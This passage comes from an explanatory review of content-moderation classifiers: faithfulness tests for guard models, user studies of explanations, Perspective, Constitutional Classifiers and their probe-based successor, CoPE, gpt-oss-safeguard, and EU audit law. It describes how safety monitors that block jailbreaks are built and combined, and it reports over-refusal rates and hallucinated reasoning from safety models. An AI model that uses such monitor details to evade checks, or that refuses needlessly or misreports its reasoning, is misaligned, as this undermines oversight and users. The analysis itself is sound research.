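The large drop on AEGIS2.0 is also hard to interpret because masking can change the correct answer. Without "hack" and "steal", the request above could come from someone who has forgotten a password, and a good guard should stop flagging it. The test still uses the original label, so F1 falls even if the guard responds sensibly. Islam and Surdeanu's table also has no row for masking randomly chosen words, which would show how much of the drop comes from removing any words from a short prompt.

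Islam and colleagues use a finer measure for ARBITER's evidence phrases. They delete the first phrase, the first two, the first three and then all of them, rerunning the guard each time and recording the probability of "unsafe". The average drop from the original probability across the four deletions is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For example, if the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30, the drops are 0.15, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.65, and the AOPC is 0.44. They conclude that ARBITER relies on the phrases it cites.

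The test covers only unsafe prompts that ARBITER correctly flagged. The phrases might be less faithful for false alarms, when users are most likely to demand an explanation. Each rerun also produces new arguments and a new comparison, so a drop shows that the phrase matters somewhere in the process, but not that it acts through the guard's written reasoning.

A successful deletion test proves that the classifier's verdict depends on the deleted words, given the rest of the text. Those words may still be a poor basis for the verdict, as when a classifier flags harmless text because it contains an identity term.

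The masking test also doesn't prove that the list of marked words is complete, and training on another model's marks makes gaps likely. Suppose LEG had learned to flag prompts that mention Muslims. GPT-4o-mini would probably not have marked "Muslim" as an unsafe word, so LEG would have learned to leave it unmarked while still using it for the verdict. The marks would look sensible, and LEG could still do well on the masking test because the marked words also affect the verdict. An auditor has to change the words that the guard did *not* cite to find the fault, for example with an identity swap. The policy guard that cited the right rule but ignored what that rule permitted had a similar gap between citation and verdict.

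### Which explanations people prefer

An explanation's popularity is not a reliable sign that it is faithful. In *ToxCCIn*, Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) compared explanations from a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with those from logistic regression. Their transformer scores the toxicity of each part of a comment and uses the highest score for the whole comment. Participants preferred its explanations to those from logistic regression, which researchers often treat as a standard example of an interpretable method.

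One plausible reason is that the transformer takes neighbouring words into account, while a logistic regression over single words gives "broken" the same weight in "legs broken" as in "broken link". An exact account of the regression's sum can therefore look foolish. The transformer's explanation is also faithful in one respect, because the highest-scoring part determines the result. But a reader cannot work out why that part received its score, and the ratings measure only how good the explanations looked. An auditor may care more about being able to recompute the verdict, which the logistic regression allows.

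### Whether people notice mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested what people can do with an interpretable model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The predictions were the same in all versions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

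Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, which is what interpretable models are supposed to help people do. But these participants did not follow the model's advice more closely than others. When the model made a large mistake, such as pricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting for it. The researchers suspect information overload, since people who are busy with the weights may pay less attention to the apartment's strangeness. Pointing out the unusual features helped.

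These results give reason to doubt that reviewers will spot a bad verdict just because they can see the rule, though they may not transfer fully to moderation. The participants were online workers, not trained reviewers, and most people find it easier to judge whether a comment is a threat than to price an apartment. If a model flags "His leg is broken and the ambulance crew know where he is" as a threat, a moderator can see the mistake without looking at the model's weights. Reviewers are probably more likely to miss errors in long posts, unfamiliar slang and agent actions, where they have less knowledge to check the model against.

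Written explanations carry a different risk, because they can persuade people even when they are wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 online workers to check factual claims, some using search results and others reading a language model's explanation. Those who read explanations were faster and about equally accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Showing people arguments both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than search results did.

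ARBITER's two arguments might work the same way for a moderator if the interface shows both along with the label. YuFeng-XGuard's reasons and RealGuard's explanations support only one verdict, as did the explanations that misled people in the fact-checking study. There is no evidence from a similar experiment for any of the three guards. Such an experiment would need to deliberately include wrong verdicts and count how many of them moderators overturn with each kind of explanation and with no explanation.

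### Whether explanations save time

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) measured how explanations affected the speed of professional moderators. Generic explanations did not change the time per decision, and moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations, which point to the parts of a post that make it a violation, cut the time by 7.4%. If a decision normally takes 20 seconds, a moderator could review about 1,555 posts in eight hours instead of 1,440.

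The time saved is modest for one person but considerable for a platform with thousands of moderators. It also gives some reason to prefer explanations like LEG's marked words to general paragraphs, although LEG's marks do not distinguish the target of an attack from the insult. Speed is only a benefit if accuracy holds up, because an explanation that led moderators to approve the classifier's verdict without reading the post would save even more time.

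### Whether people can repair the model

Someone who finds a bad reason still needs a way to act on it. The practitioners in the AutoSpec study preferred rules for this, but they only proposed edits. No one was asked to repair a model in the experiments with apartment prices, factual claims and moderators.

The four guards differ in what a reader can change after seeing an explanation. If LEG marks "kill" in a question about killing a computer process, the mark suggests what went wrong, but the developer has to retrain the model to fix it. ARBITER's phrases and RealGuard's explanations can also suggest what went wrong, but fixing those models requires retraining too. YuFeng-XGuard 8B also accepts policy changes in its prompt, so an operator who disagrees with a reason can add or reword a category of harm without retraining.

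*YuFeng-XGuard* reports how well this works on two test sets built by its developers. When they added a new rule for an online shop, the guard caught 84% of the violations, and 99% of the cases it flagged were violations. When they changed the scope of an existing category, it caught 89% of the violations, but only 65% of the cases it flagged were violations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did worse on both sets, with an F1 of 0.77 against the guard's 0.91 for the new rule, and 0.67 against 0.75 for the changed scope.

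When an operator edits a policy because of a bad explanation, the edit usually changes the policy's scope, for example by adding "allow traps for mice". The operator cannot tell from the new wording which verdicts will change. The only way to find out is to rerun stored cases and review the verdicts that changed.

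## Classifiers in use and what the law asks of them

Outsiders can rerun stored cases this way only if they have the classifier, the policy and the cases. Operators differ in which of these they share. Jigsaw's Perspective has given outsiders little more than scores. Anthropic has published the rules from which it generates a classifier's training data. Other developers release models that anyone can run with their own policy.

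### Scores from Perspective

Perspective takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for each of five narrower attributes, such as insult and threat. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective was one of the systems tested in 83 of them. Another 140 used its scores to study online discussion, filter training data for language models or evaluate such models, and the remaining 18 were critiques.

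Jigsaw published more about Perspective than most companies do about a commercial classifier, including model cards, advice on thresholds and an early finding that the model rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. But it did not document who labelled the training comments or where the comments came from. The public part of the labelling instructions also differs from the published definition, which calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Under the instructions, either property is enough, so a rude joke counts as toxic even if it is unlikely to drive anyone away. An auditor who tested the model against the definition would count a "toxic" rating for that joke as an error, although the model had learned its labels correctly.

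Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a change log. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a public collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed. Query access was enough to detect the change, but determining how many of the 10,000 new verdicts were corrections and how many were new errors requires trusted labels.

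The same limit applies to differences between groups and languages. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders cannot establish whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments caused such a gap. If Perspective were a weighted sum over words, they could look up the Hindi word's weight, but the weight would not explain why training had made it so low.

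Perspective will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have stored Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier with these scores, but after the shutdown they cannot run an identity swap or any other test that needs a score for a new sentence. Hartmann and colleagues also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, since much of the criticism was possible only because Jigsaw had published so much.

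### A constitution that generates the training data

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, determines what such a classifier learns. The rules cover permitted as well as restricted content, which helps to limit unnecessary refusals. In the paper's chemistry example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals.

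The developers turn these rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without training to refuse writes requests for the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to each request, and another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Further programs vary the examples, for instance by translating and paraphrasing them.
4. The developers add harmless material from outside contractors and fine-tune two language models on the result, one to check prompts and one to check replies. The second model produces a score after every token, and the system stops the reply if a score exceeds the threshold.

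Sharma and colleagues note that people can learn the classifiers' intended behaviour by reading the constitution. An auditor can use the constitution to object to a missing category before running any tests. But the classifiers learn from the generated examples, and nothing guarantees that their verdicts follow the rules. A mistake can enter at any of the four steps, just as it can when people label examples under a written policy. To find it, the auditor would need the generated data or a separate set of labelled cases. Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of the method for security reasons.

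With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. But they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

### A probe in front of a larger classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the cost by splitting the work into two stages. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its reply. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier, fine-tuned from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

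z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the total is −0.7. With an illustrative cut-off of zero, the reply continues, although the probe alone would have stopped it. Because the second stage can clear exchanges that the probe flags, the probe can be set to flag more readily. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, resulting in 500 refusals per million.

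| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies (older design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop must come from something other than the new design, such as newer models or different traffic. The system with the probe also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, though its savings in compute are much clearer.

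The refusal rate counts correct and mistaken refusals together, so it is not an error rate. If 100 of a million exchanges involved forbidden information, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes, but if 1,000 did, all 500 could be correct. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so an auditor should ask for a separate refusal rate on scientific questions.

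The probe also helps because it tends to make different mistakes from an external classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain forbidden information. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two classifiers put all the exchanges in the same order. The probe correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier than a smaller external classifier did. The researchers conclude that the errors of a probe and an external classifier are more independent than those of two external classifiers.

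If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful exchanges and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same exchanges, the second classifier adds nothing. The probe uses activations from the model that is writing the reply, whereas an external classifier has only the text, which may explain the difference. The evidence is somewhat indirect because rank correlation does not measure how many mistakes the classifiers share. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the best weights for each pair on the test set, which makes the combined results look slightly too good. This probably matters little, since equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

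### Why a linear probe is still opaque

The formula for the probe is as simple as the one for the weighted sum in the football example:

probability of harm = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is a list of activations, W the list of their weights, b a constant and σ the logistic function. The difference is in the inputs. The football model adds points for "broken" and "know where", which a reader understands. The probe adds up activations from every layer of a language model. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, which means 188,416 weights on numbers without names. An auditor could calculate that one activation in layer 30 added 0.04 to the score, but this would not reveal what in the text that activation responded to. Using fewer layers would shorten the list, but it made the probe worse at detecting harm.

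The probe's training makes its scores even harder to interpret. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, although the opening of a harmful reply may be innocent. Training therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most harmful. If three positions in a reply have scores of −2, 0 and 3, they receive 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7% of the weight. This barely penalizes the probe for rating an innocent opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. The probe also averages its scores over 16 tokens during training, and uses a moving average in operation, so that one odd token cannot stop a reply. As a result, the token at which the score crosses the threshold may not be where the harmful content is.

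In these experiments, the training labels came from another Constitutional Classifier, so one more opaque model stood between the constitution and the verdict.

Linearity makes some checks easier for an auditor who has the weights. The auditor can calculate exactly how much each activation contributes to the output, and a sparse autoencoder like the one Fomin used might show which features lie behind that contribution. The auditor would still need to test whether the features' labels are accurate.

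### Policies that the model reads at run time

Other models take the policy as an input alongside the text. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 9 billion weights. It answers with a single digit, 0 or 1, and gives no reasons. The researchers released the weights, so anyone can run it.

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed their training method to make the model follow the policy instead of a general sense of what is offensive. The same text appears with several policies that require different labels. For example, one policy might prohibit any threat of injury and another only threats against players. The comment about the referee breaks the first but not the second, so a model that judged by tone alone would get one of the two wrong. For some subjects, they wrote 15 to 25 versions of the policy.

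This only works if each policy is clear enough to give one right answer. To check that, CoPE's developers had a language model reword the policy and used an automated tool to label the same texts under both wordings. People reviewed the texts on which the two labels differed and revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. An auditor could use the same check on any written policy, because the check doesn't require correct labels to start with. But if the tool made the same mistake under both wordings, nobody reviewed the text, and the mistake could remain in the data used to train and test CoPE.

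| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, developers' own | 91 | 87 | 74 |
| Hate speech, public benchmark | 84 | 84 | 83 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | – |

The table gives F1 scores. On hate speech, CoPE leads Llama Guard 3 by 17 points on its developers' own test set but by only one point on the public benchmark, so the other rows may also overstate its lead. On harassment, 31% of the texts CoPE flagged did not break the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested it only in English and have not systematically checked whether it treats different groups fairly. The scores also do not measure how often a verdict changes when the policy does. Measuring that requires tests like Sadhu and colleagues' crossed cases.

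If an operator publishes its policy and the exact version of CoPE it uses, anyone can run a disputed comment through it again. This is a clear advance on Perspective, but rerunning the comment only confirms the verdict and does not show how CoPE applied the policy.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which also have public weights, write out their reasoning, but this may not close the gap. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. An auditor can notice when the reasoning cites a rule that isn't in the policy. It is much harder to tell whether the reasoning affected the verdict, even when it cites the right rule.

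OpenAI also tested the models with several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, the smaller one on 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that uses the same approach, on 52.2%. Accuracy on a single policy may be much higher. For example, with five policies and unrelated errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right on 47% of texts. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so outsiders cannot work out the error rate for a single one.

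Running such a model on all content takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews. Only the selected content gets written reasoning, so if the first classifier misses a harmful text, the auditor has at most a score to work with. OpenAI also adjusts its policies after a launch, so a useful record of a verdict must include the policy in force at the time.

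Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, including version numbers, a clear statement of what the tool measures, and access for auditors to the weights and labelling instructions. They find that no available classifier meets both of the first two. None of the ten requires a model whose decisions a person can follow.

### Reasons and accuracy figures under EU law

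The main EU law on moderation is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Its Article 17 requires a platform that removes a post to give the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the rule the post broke, the facts the platform relied on and any automated means used in the decision.

For the football comment, a platform could cite its policy on threats, quote the comment and add that a classifier had detected it, whether the classifier was a rule list or a neural network. The duty to state the facts relied on comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation, because a platform with an opaque classifier may not know which part of the comment determined the verdict. But Article 17 does not require the platform to disclose the words or weights behind a score.

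Article 15 deals with the moderation system as a whole. According to the copy in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a company's public reports must describe its automated moderation, the purposes it serves and any safeguards, and include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small firms are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

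Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, note that "accuracy" is a vague term in the Act. The Bangla classifier's score, for example, depends heavily on how accuracy is measured. If 1% of prompts were unsafe, the classifier would be right on 80% of all prompts and catch 88% of the unsafe ones, but only 4% of its flags would be correct. A program that flagged nothing would be right on 99% of prompts while catching none of the unsafe ones.

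The reports must also give the number of decisions that the platform reversed after complaints. A platform that used this number as its error count would miss harmful posts that stayed up and wrong removals that nobody challenged. Its error rate would also depend on what it divided by. If it removed 10,000 posts, decided 200 complaints and reversed 100 removals, the rate would be 1% of removals or 50% of complaints decided.

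### What independent auditors have to examine

Very large platforms and search engines must also undergo an independent audit at least once a year (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024) sets out the detailed rules. The platform selects and hires the auditor, and must provide all the data needed for the audit and access to documents, computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. It must also explain the relevant algorithms and how they interact. These duties extend to information held by contractors, so a platform cannot refuse to help just because another company supplies its classifier.

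This goes far beyond query access. The regulation does not mention model weights, but an auditor who needed them could argue they are part of the necessary data. The regulation also treats an error in the testing environment as a misstatement by the platform. That would presumably cover the substituted answers in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, although the auditor would still have to detect them.

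Auditors have broad access but do not have to test every classifier. For each legal duty, they must test the platform's internal controls and analyse information about compliance, including information about algorithms. They must test compliance with the duty itself, and any algorithms involved, only if they have reasonable doubts or judge such tests necessary. Doubts may arise from their own scepticism, outside evidence or events such as a crisis. In a memorandum on the rules, the European Commission called for particular attention to methods for auditing algorithms, but much still depends on the auditor's judgement.

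The platform also influences the standard it has to meet. Auditors base their criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses to monitor itself. If they object to a benchmark, they can still conclude "positive with comments". For example, a platform might aim to catch 90% of threats on a test set that contains only explicit ones. Its classifier could meet this target and still miss most veiled threats, so the audit is useful only if the auditor questions the test set.

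The rules are stricter about published figures. Auditors must assess whether these figures contain material errors or omissions that would make them misleading. If a platform reports that 95% of its removals are correct, an auditor can draw 400 at random and have people relabel them. If only 360 are correct, the true rate is probably between 87% and 93%, which is below the published figure. When auditors choose a sample, they must consider relevant changes to the service and concerns about particular groups, such as minors and minorities. They can do all this without understanding how the classifier works if they have the posts, the verdicts and good labels.

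Auditors aim for a "reasonable" level of assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. They reach a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative for each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If they cannot reach enough assurance for any conclusion, they must explain why. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a platform has to publish the report three months after the audit. Supervisors can take the results into account.

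### Whether the law requires an interpretable model

None of these rules requires an interpretable model. A platform that uses a neural network can comply by explaining the network's role in moderation, reporting its error rates and giving auditors the data to check them. The duty to explain algorithms to an auditor might be easier to meet with a rule list, but the regulation does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

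The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds few requirements for ordinary content moderation. Its list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring and policing but not the moderation of posts. Even for the listed uses, it requires only enough transparency for operators to interpret a system's output and use it properly, and does not require that they be able to follow the model's computation.

Rudin's weaker proposal would require reporting how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This would go further than the EU's reporting and audit rules for platforms, which let a platform publish its neural network's error rate without finding out whether an interpretable model would have done as well.
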